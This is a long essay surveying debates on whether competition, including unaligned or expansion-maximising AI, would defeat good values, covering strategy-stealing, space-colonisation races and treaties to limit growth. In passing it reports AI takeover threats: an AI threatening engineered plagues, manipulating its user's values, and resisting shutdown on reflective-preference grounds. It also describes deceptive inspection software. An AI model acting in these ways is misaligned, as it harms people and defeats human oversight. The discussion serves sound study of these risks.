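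People don't yet know what they want in the very long run, so Christiano's assumption concerns *flexible influence*, meaning resources or power that people can decide later how to use. Money, land and computing power are flexible, while a machine that can only make paperclips is not. An AI that wants paperclips may start by earning money, and an aligned AI can make the same trades and save the profits for a different purpose. The assumption fails when the winning plan works only for someone who already has a particular goal.

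### Ninety-nine groups against one AI

Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 per cent. Christiano hoped that at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources would then go to things people like. He relied on a proof in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* (2017).

In Taylor's game, every player chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed total. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they swap shares and nothing else changes. If the minority has one player in every hundred, the majority can divide into 99 groups of the minority's size, each independently using the minority's strategy. By symmetry, all 100 groups expect the same share, so the minority expects 1 per cent of the total and the majority 99 per cent.

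More generally, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least that fraction of the total. The guarantee therefore rises in steps, at 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. If 66 players face a coalition of 34, they can form only one group of 34, and the remaining 32 might earn nothing, so Taylor's method guarantees them only half. A commenter on her post pointed out that in some games a coalition with nearly two-thirds of the players can't do better than half.

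Taylor also considered spying, since a small coalition may learn a large one's secrets more easily than the reverse. Her method handles this because the 99 groups share no secret plan. Each group needs only as much internal coordination as the minority has.

A minority has no such protection. Taylor described a game in which the players who name the most popular number split the prize. If there are 1,000 numbers, a majority can secretly pick one at random and have all its members name it. The outsiders then expect at most a thousandth of the prize between them. The argument therefore favours human values only if people with aligned AI start with most of the resources. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on Christiano's essay that he was mainly worried that people would fail to solve alignment but deploy unaligned systems anyway, and that those systems would end up with most of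 the resources.

A head start is another kind of unequal position, because a group that arrives second cannot copy the strategy of arriving first. The strategy-stealing argument therefore applies mainly to contests decided by performance and cost.

Even there, the proof works only if the majority knows the minority's strategy and can use it. An AI that owns land beside a river might get cheap electricity by building a dam, but a group in a desert can't copy the dam. It has to copy something more general, such as a method for finding the cheapest local source of power. Taylor recognised this problem and left open how to translate a rival's strategy into such a method.

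### The earlier optimistic case

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argued that selection does not favour selfishness as such, although many people expect competition to eliminate altruism because evolution seems to have produced selfish animals. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself both need to survive, gather resources and stop the other from taking everything. The altruist can put off making people happy while her rival is expanding.

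Christiano gave two reasons why history looks different. Animals rarely plan backwards from distant outcomes, so they expand only if immediate drives, such as hunger, happen to make them. Parents also can't reliably pass on their values. A charitable foundation has the same difficulty, since its aims gradually drift towards those of the people it can hire. Machines that plan far ahead and choose their successors' goals could escape both limits. Selection among them would favour patience, as it does among traders, and Christiano thought people's wishes for the distant future are mostly altruistic.

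He also thought altruists would create most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1 per cent of its resources. Self-interested people might make their own lives pleasant, but would have little reason to create large new populations or ensure that later generations enjoyed life. On this view, altruists need only keep a share of the resources for the future to be good.

One reader of *Why might the future be good?* objected that the systems with stable values that people can build in time may be too inefficient to survive against other designs. Christiano accepted that values might change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He thought people would probably handle this, but was less than 90 per cent confident.

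Carl Shulman (2012) applied similar reasoning in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* to two civilisations colonising space from neighbouring starting points. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with happy people, while the "Locusts" only want to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the two would be almost equally competitive, because the Eudaimonians could spread at nearly full speed and wait to create happy people until they had reached the most distant galaxies they could.

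Both civilisations would send out self-copying machines, which would have to carry huge stores of technical knowledge. An instruction to create happy lives later might add a billionth to that information. Since the data would be a small part of the machine's mass, Shulman suggested that the instruction might slow travel by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had covered 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is less than the effect of random accidents on the way.

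Robin Hanson agreed in a comment that this could work, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it's easier to program self-control into a probe than to find it in a human. His calculation assumes that a civilisation can put off acting on its good values until after the expansion. One that also wanted to treat every conscious worker well during the expansion would face a larger burden than carrying an extra line of instructions.

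### Where copying breaks down

Christiano's 2019 essay lists eleven ways strategy-stealing could fail, of which he considered alignment the most important. If every highly capable AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would serve people who wanted paperclips but would be a terrible strategy for everyone else. If alignment is possible but takes substantial extra resources, unaligned systems have a smaller advantage of the same kind.

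Goals that are hard to measure create a similar problem for institutions. A company can count this quarter's sales more easily than it can judge whether its customers' lives have improved. If large organisations work much better when they pursue goals that are easy to measure, people who care about subtler goals can't build equally effective ones. Christiano was less worried about this than about AI, because today's institutions depend on people. A company with 10,000 employees may be much more capable than any individual, but most of its gains go to workers and shareholders.

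Precise goals may also be easier to combine. Two AI systems that can each write down exactly what they want might agree to pursue a weighted average of their goals and act as a single agent. People who are still working out what they want cannot do that, but Christiano suggested that they could hold a lottery. If ten groups each owned 1 per cent of the world's resources and couldn't agree on how to run a joint project, they could draw lots for control of the whole 10 per cent. Each group's expected share would still be 1 per cent, and the winner could act on a larger scale.

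Human bodies are a weakness that an unaligned AI may not share. It could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people need, and an aligned AI could not make the same threat in return. But machines depend on power stations and chip factories, so this asymmetry might sometimes favour people.

An opponent might also manipulate people without harming them physically. If an AI's goal is to do whatever Paul wants, an opponent can redirect the AI by changing what Paul wants. Paul could protect himself by speaking to almost nobody, but few people would accept that life. Some values may also be easier to spread than others. Christiano imagined that "maximise the complexity of the universe" might win converts more easily than a subtle account of what makes life good. He found this case difficult because people can change their minds for good reasons, and he didn't want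 to protect them from sound arguments.

Christiano took a similar view of changes between generations. A sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the future had almost no way to secure them. If the nobleman instead thought that later generations would be wiser and should get what they wanted, he had only to help civilisation survive. Christiano worried much less about ordinary generational change than about other kinds of *value drift*, meaning changes in the values that control the future.

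People care about things besides long-run influence, so impatience puts them at a disadvantage. Suppose the AI with 1 per cent of resources invests everything, while people invest a tenth of their 99 per cent and spend the rest on themselves. The AI then owns about 9 per cent of the total investment. Christiano called this a one-time advantage, and noted that a majority could take some of it back by taxing savers. The advantage is one-time if people leave their investment to grow. If they keep drawing on it, it grows more slowly than the AI's and their share continues to fall. The cryptographer Wei Dai replied in the comments that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the universe's potential value.

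Threats violate Taylor's assumption that the players are dividing a fixed total. A group with 1 per cent of the world's power might threaten to destroy everything unless it received half. The majority has far more to lose, so it can't copy that strategy. A group that doesn't care whether the world survives can also use risky technologies that others avoid.

Small groups have a milder version of the same advantage when a risk threatens everyone. Lukas Finnveden noted in a comment that they have less reason to contribute to public goods, such as reducing the chance of extinction, but benefit from them equally. Suppose a precaution takes 1 unit of resources and saves 50 units, which the groups share in proportion to their size. A group with 99 per cent gains 49.5 units, so it will take the precaution. A group with 1 per cent gains half a unit, which is less than the precaution takes, so it leaves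 the precaution to others.

Christiano concluded that the assumption is strictly false but close enough to the truth for people to act as if it held. A large majority can also stop a minority from doing something harmful, rather than having to copy it. Twenty-three of his readers gave a probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation. Their median answer was 28 per cent, and only four went above 50 per cent. Because readers chose whether to answer, the poll is weak evidence of what experts think, but it shows that people who know the argument can reject its conclusion.

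### Can an AI be obedient and competitive?

Christiano had proposed AI systems that serve their users' short-term preferences, including the preference to stay in control, rather than pursue a fixed theory of human values. Wei Dai's main objection was that such obedience conflicts with long-run success, because an AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will lose ground to an unaligned AI that plans for centuries and has no such constraint.

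He gave the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. Knowing that the opponent is gaining better positions doesn't help the person unless they hand all their decisions to an AI of their own that plays directly to win, whatever they think of individual moves.

Christiano replied that a user's short-term preference could be for the AI to acquire flexible influence and leave the user in charge of it. He didn't mean instructions such as "start a car company". If the user accepted that other AIs were gathering more useful resources, his own AI would serve him better by doing the same. It should also follow the preferences he would have on reflection, which could take account of facts he hadn't noticed.

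Wei Dai thought this answer used "short-term preferences" in two senses. An AI that schedules a meeting or fixes a bug is fairly easy to check, and therefore safe, but it won't outcompete a rival that plans centuries ahead. An AI that decides for itself which resources its user would value on reflection might keep up, but the user can't easily check its decisions. It might even resist the user's attempt to switch it off if it believed that he would, on reflection, want it to continue. Christiano acknowledged that people might want to make AI systems accept correction in all cases, as a safeguard against such errors.

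Wei Dai asked for a step-by-step account of how a person and an AI would match a superhuman strategy while the person stayed in control. Other AI systems might help the person evaluate plans he couldn't understand alone, as Christiano proposed in his wider research. This could work only if people can trust those systems, so strategy-stealing would depend on solving a large part of the alignment problem.

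### Waste that everyone would avoid

Even if people solve that problem, and AI systems of every kind pursue their owners' goals equally well, good values might still lose because of their value cost, Carlsmith argued in a 2025 talk. He distinguished this cost from the waste of an arms race.

Suppose two groups are claiming 100 units of unowned resources. If neither rushes, each gets 50. If both rush, each still gets 50 but burns 20, leaving 30. If only one rushes, it seizes 90 and burns 36, leaving 54, while the other gets 10. The first group wants resources to use later. Its rival is either an AI that wants material for paperclips or an AI with *expansion-maximising values*, meaning it values growth and consumption for their own sake.

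| | Left for the first group | Left for a paperclip maker | Seized by an expansion-maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both rush | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Only the rival rushes | 10 | 54 | 90 |

The paperclip maker does better by rushing, whatever the first group does. But if both rush, each gets 30 instead of a possible 50, so an enforceable agreement would help them equally. Better technology might make such agreements easier to enforce, and Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding much of this waste.

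The expansion-maximiser counts everything it seizes, including what it burns, so it gains nothing by agreeing to hold back and take 50 each instead of racing. The first group might still get it to agree by giving it 60 units and keeping 40, if it cares how much it consumes and not how soon. The paperclip maker would have accepted 50, so the expansion-maximiser would get 10 more units because of its values, even though both rivals have the same technology.

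Carlsmith describes a civilisation that reaches a new galaxy and burns it as fast as possible to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. A paperclip maker would find this absurd, because it wants the galaxy's material. Shulman's Eudaimonians would burn resources only when the extra speed left them with more to use in the end.

### Other costs of having good values

Moral constraints are a more familiar source of value cost. A good agent may refuse to lie, steal or threaten civilians while its rival does all three. The most effective strategy might also involve creating conscious workers that suffer, and an agent that wants to prevent suffering could copy it only by causing suffering. Wei Dai suggested that an unaligned AI might adopt such a method to make its strategy impossible to copy, though Christiano wasn't sure this could be done.

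How much a constraint disadvantages an agent depends on what the constraint rules out. If honesty slowed growth only slightly, an honest agent could still hold a large share when the expansion ended. But an agent that ruled out a particular weapon could lose everything in one war. Carlsmith also warns against taking comfort from the recent success of liberal democracies, since in about a century people have tried very few of the political systems that might be possible.

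Thinking about values takes time as well. Flexible influence partly solves this problem, because people can gather resources first and decide what to do with them later. But some questions about values come up while they are still gathering resources. An agent that stops to ask whether its methods cause suffering may lose ground to one that never asks, even if the second agent would be horrified by the answer and is therefore making a mistake by its own standards.

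Protecting against value drift can also put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. A developer that checks whether each new AI system has kept its predecessor's goals will release new systems more slowly than one that doesn't. Shulman pointed out that computers can resist random changes far better than living things can, because they can compare spare copies and correct errors. But this doesn't help much when an AI designs a successor that thinks in a new way, because the new design has no earlier copy to compare it with.

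Expansion-maximising values could also develop gradually. A company may at first want growth to fund something else. If managers who come to love growth for its own sake expand faster, the original purpose may fade. Carlsmith describes this as a steady pressure, which can favour a partly expansionist agent long before anything like a pure one exists.

Christiano's 2013 essay gives a reason to doubt that this pressure would last. A perfect planner that wants resources for some later purpose will expand whenever expansion helps, so it gains nothing from also valuing expansion for its own sake. The pressure comes from imperfect planning and from things the planner refuses to sacrifice while expanding. Better AI might eliminate the planning errors, but the pressure from those refusals would remain.

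People may disagree about strategy-stealing partly because "values" has two meanings. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's talk distinguished the habits by which an animal or a traditional culture survives from goals unrelated to survival, such as making paperclips. An agent can postpone making paperclips while it competes, but it can't set aside its habits without changing how it lives. People who think of values as habits therefore find strategy-stealing much less plausible.

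### Has Carlsmith chosen an unusually strong rival?

Strategy-stealing cannot hold for every possible pair of values, and Carlsmith admits that it is slightly unfair to search all possible values for the ones that beat good values most easily. Real rivals might also have moral constraints or vulnerable people to protect, so it matters which rivals are likely to arise. Shulman argued that the first probes would take a huge effort to launch, and that few people would support a project whose only product was more probes. His argument makes a deliberate launch by a whole society less likely, but it doesn't make the gradual change that Carlsmith describes or a mistake by one developer any less likely.

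Good values may also bring advantages. A trader known for honesty can save money on contracts, guards and lawyers, and people who trust one another can share resources before they have agreed on every detail of their use. But a ruthless agent can steal this strategy too, behaving honestly for as long as that benefits it and breaking its word when the prize is large enough. Trustworthiness is a lasting advantage only if others can tell it from imitation. If they could inspect an AI's goals, an honest AI could prove that it was trustworthy, and honest agents might exclude those that couldn't from their agreements. Without such inspection, a good agent's reputation may be no better than a ruthless one's until the ruthless one betrays someone.

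Competition might preserve some of what people value even if expansion-maximisers won. They would need great intelligence to build spacecraft and solve new problems, and they would keep learning. Carlsmith suggests that their world might contain a changing variety of competing strategies, more like an ecosystem than a universe of identical paperclips. He compares it to nature, whose value people already dispute. He still thinks nobody should simply allow unrestrained competition, because it could plausibly be very bad.

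Someone in Carlsmith's audience asked why AI competition wouldn't work more like a market, which rewards sellers for giving people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to buyers in proportion to their wealth. Two unconscious machines, one that wants staples and one that wants paperclips, could both gain from trade without benefiting any conscious being.

At a workshop on the world after AGI, Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition between states can preserve citizens' welfare under certain conditions. One such condition, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, is that only two states are competing.

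## In the settlement of space, does the first or the fastest win?

An AI that wanted to maximise its expansion might use up a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. This would be pointless unless small differences in arrival time mattered, and they would matter a great deal if every star system went to whoever got there first. But over long distances the order of arrival depends mainly on speed, which depends on engineering and on how many resources a group will use. A group with a long head start could still lose nearly all of these systems because its probes were slightly slower.

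### When does a faster probe overtake an earlier one?

Suppose one probe leaves the solar system at speed v1, and a second leaves D years later at a higher speed, v2. The first takes L/v1 years to cover a distance L, and the second takes L/v2. They arrive together when L/v1 = D + L/v2, which gives:

catch-up distance = v1v2D/(v2 − v1)

A probe travelling at 0.909 of light speed catches one that left a year earlier at 0.900 after about 91 light years, so the earlier probe arrives first only at stars closer than that. The earlier probe has then been travelling for 101 years, or D(1 + v1/(v2 − v1)), where D is its head start and v1 and v2 are the speeds of the earlier and later probes. This is the overtaking formula for growing firms, with speeds in place of growth rates.

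Over the roughly 2.5 million light years to the Andromeda galaxy, a speed advantage of about four parts in a million makes up for a ten-year head start. Sandberg used the same condition in *Space races* (2018) to work out when a group should delay its launch to build better probes. He found that for a journey of a billion light years at close to light speed, an improvement in speed of about one part in a billion is worth waiting a year for.

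The later, faster group also gets most of the galaxies, because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. If galaxies are evenly spread, an earlier group that uses its head start to claim the inner half of the radius gets only an eighth of them.

Nothing can travel faster than light, so a faster first probe leaves a rival less room to improve on its speed. The table gives the distance within which no later probe could overtake the first, however advanced its technology.

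| Speed of the first probe (fraction of light speed) | Largest possible speed advantage | Distance a one-year head start secures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 1 light year |
| 0.9 | 11% | 9 light years |
| 0.99 | 1% | 99 light years |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 999 light years |

The light-speed limit therefore protects an early starter close to home. But the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so even in the last row a slightly faster rival could still reach most of the galaxy first. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 of light speed, however, takes about 3.5 times as much launch energy.

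A practical speed limit below that of light could protect a head start over much longer distances. At these speeds a grain of dust can destroy a probe, and hydrogen between the stars acts like a beam of radiation. If both groups reach the same limit, the earlier probe stays ahead unless it breaks down. However, Sandberg calculates that heavier probes can survive dust at slightly higher speeds, so a richer group that started later could send heavier probes and overtake the earlier one over millions of light years.

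The formula assumes that both probes follow the same route at constant speed, need no time to accelerate or brake, and cross space that isn't expanding. The last assumption fails badly over billions of light years.

### How much does it take to begin?

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilisation could start settling other galaxies with a tiny share of the solar system's resources. They assume that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task. Their probes carry a *replicator*, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself and whatever else it needs. They suggest the replicator could weigh 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can already grow into a large tree that makes more acorns.

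The launch energy would come from a swarm of mirrors around the sun, built from the planet Mercury. Machines would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to lift material into orbit, where they would turn half of it into more collectors. Each new collector would speed up the mining. In Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation, the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years and remove most of its mass in the last four. The swarm would need less than 0.1 per cent of the mass of all the planets.

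Fixed launchers would then fire the probes, which would carry fuel only for braking. To brake from 80 per cent of light speed with a fusion rocket, a 30-gram replicator needs a 15-tonne probe. Sending two probes to each of about 760 million galaxies would take six hours of the sun's output, even if inefficiency wasted five-sixths of it.

These figures depend heavily on the guess that a replicator weighs 30 grams. With a 500-tonne replicator, based on a design from 1980, the same launch would take 11,400 years. That is still short compared with the journey, but a long time for a civilisation to keep to one plan. Probes would also have trouble getting beyond the nearest galaxies if space contained ten times as many large dust grains as Armstrong and Sandberg assumed.

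Speed also determines which galaxies a group can reach, because the expansion of the universe carries the most distant ones away too quickly to catch. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, while probes at 99 per cent could reach 4.1 billion. Even without rivals, a group with the slower probes would miss most of the galaxies that the faster ones could reach.

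A head start counts for more during construction than during flight. Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions imply that the mining equipment doubles roughly every eight months. If two equally capable groups mined Mercury and one began a year earlier, that group would have nearly three times as much equipment as the other when the planet's material ran out, and would own about three-quarters of the mirrors. A group that arrived later still would have to build further out, where the existing mirrors could block its sunlight. In Davidson's argument, written for Forethought, such first claims could make a temporary lead permanent.

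Existing law does little to prevent this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon or planets as their territory, but governments disagree about how far it restricts mining. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own what they extract. Neither limits how much of a planet, or of the sun's light, one group may take.

### What selection favours at the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asked what kind of settlers would lead an expansion through space after a very long time. In his model, "oases" such as stars are scattered through nearly empty space. A colony grows at an oasis, then turns its resources into "seeds" and launches them towards other oases. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy most of the seeds. The first seed to land gets the oasis, and nobody enforces property rights over empty ones. The model ignores differences in how hard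 oases are to defend.

The speed of the frontier depends on the time between one landing and the next, including the years a colony spends growing before it launches its own probes. If each hop is 10 light years, probes travel at 0.9 of light speed, and colonies wait 40 years before launching, each generation takes 51 years and the frontier advances at only about a fifth of light speed. Raising the probes' speed to 0.99 of light speed saves one year per generation, while shortening the wait by a tenth saves four, so improving a colony's industry may speed up expansion more than improving its probes' engines.

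In Hanson's analysis, if each frontier colony produced more than one surviving successor, some colonies could launch earlier, with fewer seeds, and pull ahead while still maintaining their numbers. Their descendants would become the new frontier. This process would stop only when the frontier moved at the highest speed it could sustain and each colony had on average one surviving successor.

At that point a colony has no spare resources. Suppose it can launch 1,000 seeds, of which one survives on average. If it keeps a tenth of its resources for art, comfort or anything else, it launches 900 seeds and has an average of 0.9 successors. After 50 generations, the number of colonies that do this will have fallen to half a per cent of what it was at the start. They could maintain their numbers by waiting longer before each launch, but then they would fall behind.

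The model therefore predicts waste, with colonies turning every resource that supports fast growth into seeds, nearly all of which die in flight. Colonies also invest heavily in tougher seeds. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives, halving the danger per light year raises the odds to one in a million, so a million tougher seeds produce as many survivors as a trillion ordinary ones.

Colonists at the frontier leave alone resources that support only slow growth. Hanson compared the frontier to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and mostly spares the thick trunks. Colonists who fell behind would try to catch up rather than settle down to use what remained, if they had kept their ancestors' preferences.

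In Hanson's model, the colonists have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep up with the frontier, much as competition in an idealised market favours patient savers. But they value an investment less if it pays off only after the frontier has moved on, even if it would support a civilisation for a billion years.

Hanson acknowledged that he had left out slower waves of settlers with different preferences, who could live on what the first wave ignored. A second wave moving at 79 per cent of the first one's speed would cover about half the volume, so slow settlers might do better than the model suggests. He also left out property rights and other forms of cooperation. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) made cooperation central, arguing that the character of the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

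### Long jumps and few generations

Armstrong and Sandberg objected that Hanson's model assumes short hops and so needs many generations. Their probes would fly directly to distant galaxies and could reach every accessible star in two or three stages, so values would have little time to change on the way.

A small advantage in producing successors compounds over generations. Crossing the Milky Way in hops of 10 light years takes about 10,000 generations. Over that many generations, a type of colony with 0.1 per cent more successors per generation would become about 22,000 times as common relative to other types, compared with 0.3 per cent more common over three generations.

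Groups still compete when they make long jumps, however. If ten groups with different values launch from the solar system at different speeds, the fastest can win most of the distant galaxies in a single generation. But long jumps prevent a moderate group from gradually turning into a ruthless one, so the values of the groups able to launch at the beginning matter much more.

Long jumps may also be slower than a mixture of short and long ones. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources sends probes directly to a destination 200 light years away and arrives in 240 years. Its poorer rival would need 361 years to go directly. If the rival first settles nearby systems and uses their resources to launch faster probes, it can arrive in 214 years. It has to spend at least seven years gathering resources, but arrives too late if it spends more than 40. The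 richer group could have won by doing the same instead of leaving the nearby systems unclaimed.

### Does speed have to waste resources?

A group that wants to travel fast and reach many destinations has to divide its resources between probes and launch energy. Sandberg shows that if it turns a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest into energy with perfect efficiency, the probes can travel at √(1 − f²) of light speed. Reducing the fraction used for probes from a half to a tenth raises their speed from about 87 to 99.5 per cent of light speed, so the group gives up four-fifths of its probes to go about 15 per cent faster.

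In this model, the richer group wins if both groups can see each other's plans, because it can send a probe to every target its rival chooses and use its extra resources to make that probe faster. The poorer group needs surprise, which it could achieve by aiming a few fast probes at unexpected targets or by launching in secret while the richer group is still improving its technology.

Sandberg nevertheless doubts that a race would waste a large part of the universe. The resources within reach grow with the cube of the distance, so a group that needs a million times as much launch energy only has to gather it from a region about a hundred times as wide. Once their probes approach the speed limit set by dust and radiation, expansion-maximisers would gain almost nothing by burning a galaxy for extra energy. If the limit were higher, burning the galaxy might get them to Andromeda 1 per cent sooner,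 a lead of about 25,000 years.

Even if both groups' probes travel at the speed limit, the race could still waste resources. If many probes fail on the way, each group can improve its chances by sending more. Sandberg also warns that using resources early may be very wasteful, because a given amount of energy can support much more computation once the universe is colder. He cites an estimate that using resources too soon could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30. On that estimate, a group that had to use half its resources on the race and saved the rest would keep about half of the possible value, while one that had to use everything immediately to defend itself would lose almost all of it.

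### Would early claims last?

The assumption so far has been that whoever reaches a system first keeps it. This is reasonable if defence is easier than attack, in which case the order of arrival fixes the division of space for a very long time. If attack is easier, settlers have to remain good at fighting, and a contest over performance and cost continues after every system has an owner.

Sandberg argues that claims are secure because a defender can destroy what the attacker wants. An advanced civilisation about to lose a star system could scatter or burn its resources, leaving the invader with nothing. Distance helps the defender too. An invader that wants to occupy a system has to slow down, which in Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion design means launching 15 tonnes to deliver 30 grams. The defender may have had thousands of years to build factories and weapons using the power of a whole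 star.

This threat works only against an invader that wants the resources. Sandberg recognises that an invader with a different aim, such as eliminating a rival, might attack anyway. A defender that cares about its inhabitants may be unwilling to destroy their home, so the threat may be more credible from a civilisation with worse values.

An attacker that only wants to destroy doesn't have to brake. A one-kilogram object at 99 per cent of light speed carries the energy of about 130 megatons of TNT. If it came from 10 light years away, it would arrive only five weeks after the light from its launch. Defenders could spread out into many small habitats to make such attacks less effective, but this might interfere with how they wanted to live.

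Long timescales also favour attackers. If a system had a one-in-a-million chance of being conquered each century, its chance of surviving a billion years would be less than one in 20,000. A claim could be permanent only if defenders kept reducing the risk, or if all potential attackers lost the ability or the wish to attack.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated that there is about an 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage in most respects, and concluded that leaving expansion-maximisers completely unrestrained might lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The commenter gave no calculation or military analysis to support the 80 per cent.

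Inferring a 20 per cent expected loss from an 80 per cent chance that defence is easier also assumes that good values lose everything when attack is easier and nothing when defence is easier. But strong defences protect expansion-maximisers too. If expansion-maximisers were faster and claimed a third of the available systems before anyone else arrived, good values would lose that third permanently. The expected loss would then be about 47 per cent, with 20 per cent from the cases where attack is easier and 27 per cent from the cases where defence is easier. Easy defence therefore makes it more important to win the original race.

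Some dangers might defeat any local defence. The comments on Carlsmith's talk mention *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If a small group could trigger it deliberately, a civilisation would have to prevent it everywhere. The comments also point out that a race to launch probes could disadvantage people who want time to reflect, and make it harder to set up safeguards before settlers spread out.

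Even a civilisation with no use for other galaxies has a reason to launch early if it fears what others might do. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that it might send "police probes" ahead to stop criminals, dissidents or alien rivals from taking over. These probes could leave the galaxies undisturbed, but they would look much like an invasion to a rival, and the rival would have the same reason to launch its own.

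Police who left later would struggle to catch anyone. In an email about his model, Hanson (1998) explained that colonists without property rights already move as fast as they can sustain, so enforcing such rights could only slow them down. Catching anyone who broke the rules and slipped ahead would take roughly exponentially more resources as their lead grew. Sandberg expects enforcement to become impossible over large distances, so any rules would have to be in place before the settlers lost contact with one another.

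## Can competition be limited before small advantages decide the outcome?

Rules for space would have to be set before the settlers lost contact with one another. Rules for competition on Earth would also have to be set before one group grew too powerful, because the rest of the world can restrain a group with 1 per cent of global resources far more easily than one with 60 per cent.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the term *evolutionary future* for a world that competition has taken in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Its historical example is farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farmland fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win when they fought over land. Over thousands of years, nearly all hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Nobody chose this outcome or could have prevented it with Stone Age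 technology.

Modern societies seem to have more freedom. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels and survive, even though Assadi considers this a competitive disadvantage. He suspects this freedom may not last. Technology now changes so fast that selection has little time to favour the institutions best suited to any one stage of technology. If technology eventually stopped changing, selection would have enough time to do so.

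Assadi sees three ways to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could forbid practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants, several powers could agree to forbid them, or defence could become so strong that a community could safely ignore its rivals. If none of these happens, he finds it hard to see what else would work. Suppose someone puts the chance of no world government at 70 per cent, the chance that strong coordination then fails too at 60 per cent, and the chance that strong defence is then also missing at 50 per cent. Multiplying these gives a rough minimum of 21 per cent for the chance of an evolutionary future, leaving aside extinction and AI takeover. The chance could be lower because competition might not displace today's values if Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption were true.

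### What would the rules have to limit?

The right limit depends on why competition is going wrong.

| What the rules limit | Problem they address | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful methods, such as threatening civilians | Agents who refuse to use them lose ground | Cheats can use many of them in secret |
| Growth or military build-up | Small differences in growth rates compound | Outsiders can keep growing |
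| Creating agents with expansion-maximising values | Some rivals gain from wanting what others dread | Values are hard to inspect and can change |
| Claims on new resources | A temporary lead turns into permanent property | Everyone must accept a division in advance |

Agreements are suited to preventing waste that every party dislikes. For rivals who value expansion itself, Carlsmith says the usual answer is to keep them from arising or from growing large enough to matter. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

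A member of his audience suggested banning only those agents and leaving all other values alone. Carlsmith agreed that a narrower ban would make the problem easier, but thought every other way good values might lose would still need checking. Another listener pointed out that the first such agents would be only partly expansionist, so a ban would have to draw a line somewhere between a company that likes growth and one that wants nothing else.

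However, rules don't have to remove every advantage. Over 30 doublings, a competitor whose costs slow its growth by a factor of 1.02 still ends with 40 per cent of the total, while one slowed by a factor of 1.25 ends with 2 per cent. If property is secure once growth stops, regulators could ignore small differences and concentrate on the few that are both large and lasting.

### A binding agreement among several powers

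People sometimes limit competition without any government. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s restricted the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a spot by lot and moved to the next one every day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves.

States find this harder for two reasons, which Assadi takes from the political scientist James Fearon. They may disagree about who is stronger, and proving one's strength can mean revealing military secrets. They also can't bind themselves to keep a promise. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so it gets 60 per cent of the disputed land without fighting. The land makes it stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding more.

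One remedy is a deposit that a country loses if it cheats. If cheating would gain it 30 and inspectors have an even chance of catching it, the deposit has to be more than 60. This could work for agreements on fishing or pollution. It wouldn't deter a country that expected cheating to give it a decisive strategic advantage, because it could then seize the deposit back.

The time inspectors need to notice cheating matters as much as the penalty. If ten equal powers agreed to double their economies no more than once a year, and one of them secretly doubled twice a year, its share of the total would rise from 10 to 18 per cent after one year and 47 per cent after three. If the limit were instead 3 per cent growth a year and the cheat managed 6 per cent, its share after three years would be only 10.8 per cent. A limit on growth therefore also gives inspectors more time to catch violators.

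Countries outside the agreement are a similar danger. If the members have 95 per cent of the world economy and their output doubles every two years, an outsider with the other 5 per cent whose output doubles every year will overtake their combined output in about eight and a half years. The members would have to bring it in or restrain it before then. Today's methods for doing this are weak. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, withholds help with civilian nuclear power from countries it believes are building weapons, but it can't force anyone to comply.

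A treaty may also lose a member when a government that signed to avoid waste is replaced by one that favors expansion. The philosopher William MacAskill suggests a stronger kind of treaty in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Two countries would make all their military and police AI systems loyal to the treaty, and each would check the other's systems. Later governments would then find it very hard to break it.

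Checking those systems might be the weak point. Assadi recounts a 2015 programming contest, run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, in which entrants wrote software for a disarmament inspection. The software had to look honest to expert judges but let a country pass off other objects as nuclear warheads, so that the country could claim credit for dismantling them while keeping the real ones. The winning program accepted objects with very little fissile material. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve the problem by showing one another their code. Assadi replies that if the AIs resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more from one another's code than we learn from a brain scan.

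### How AI could make rules last

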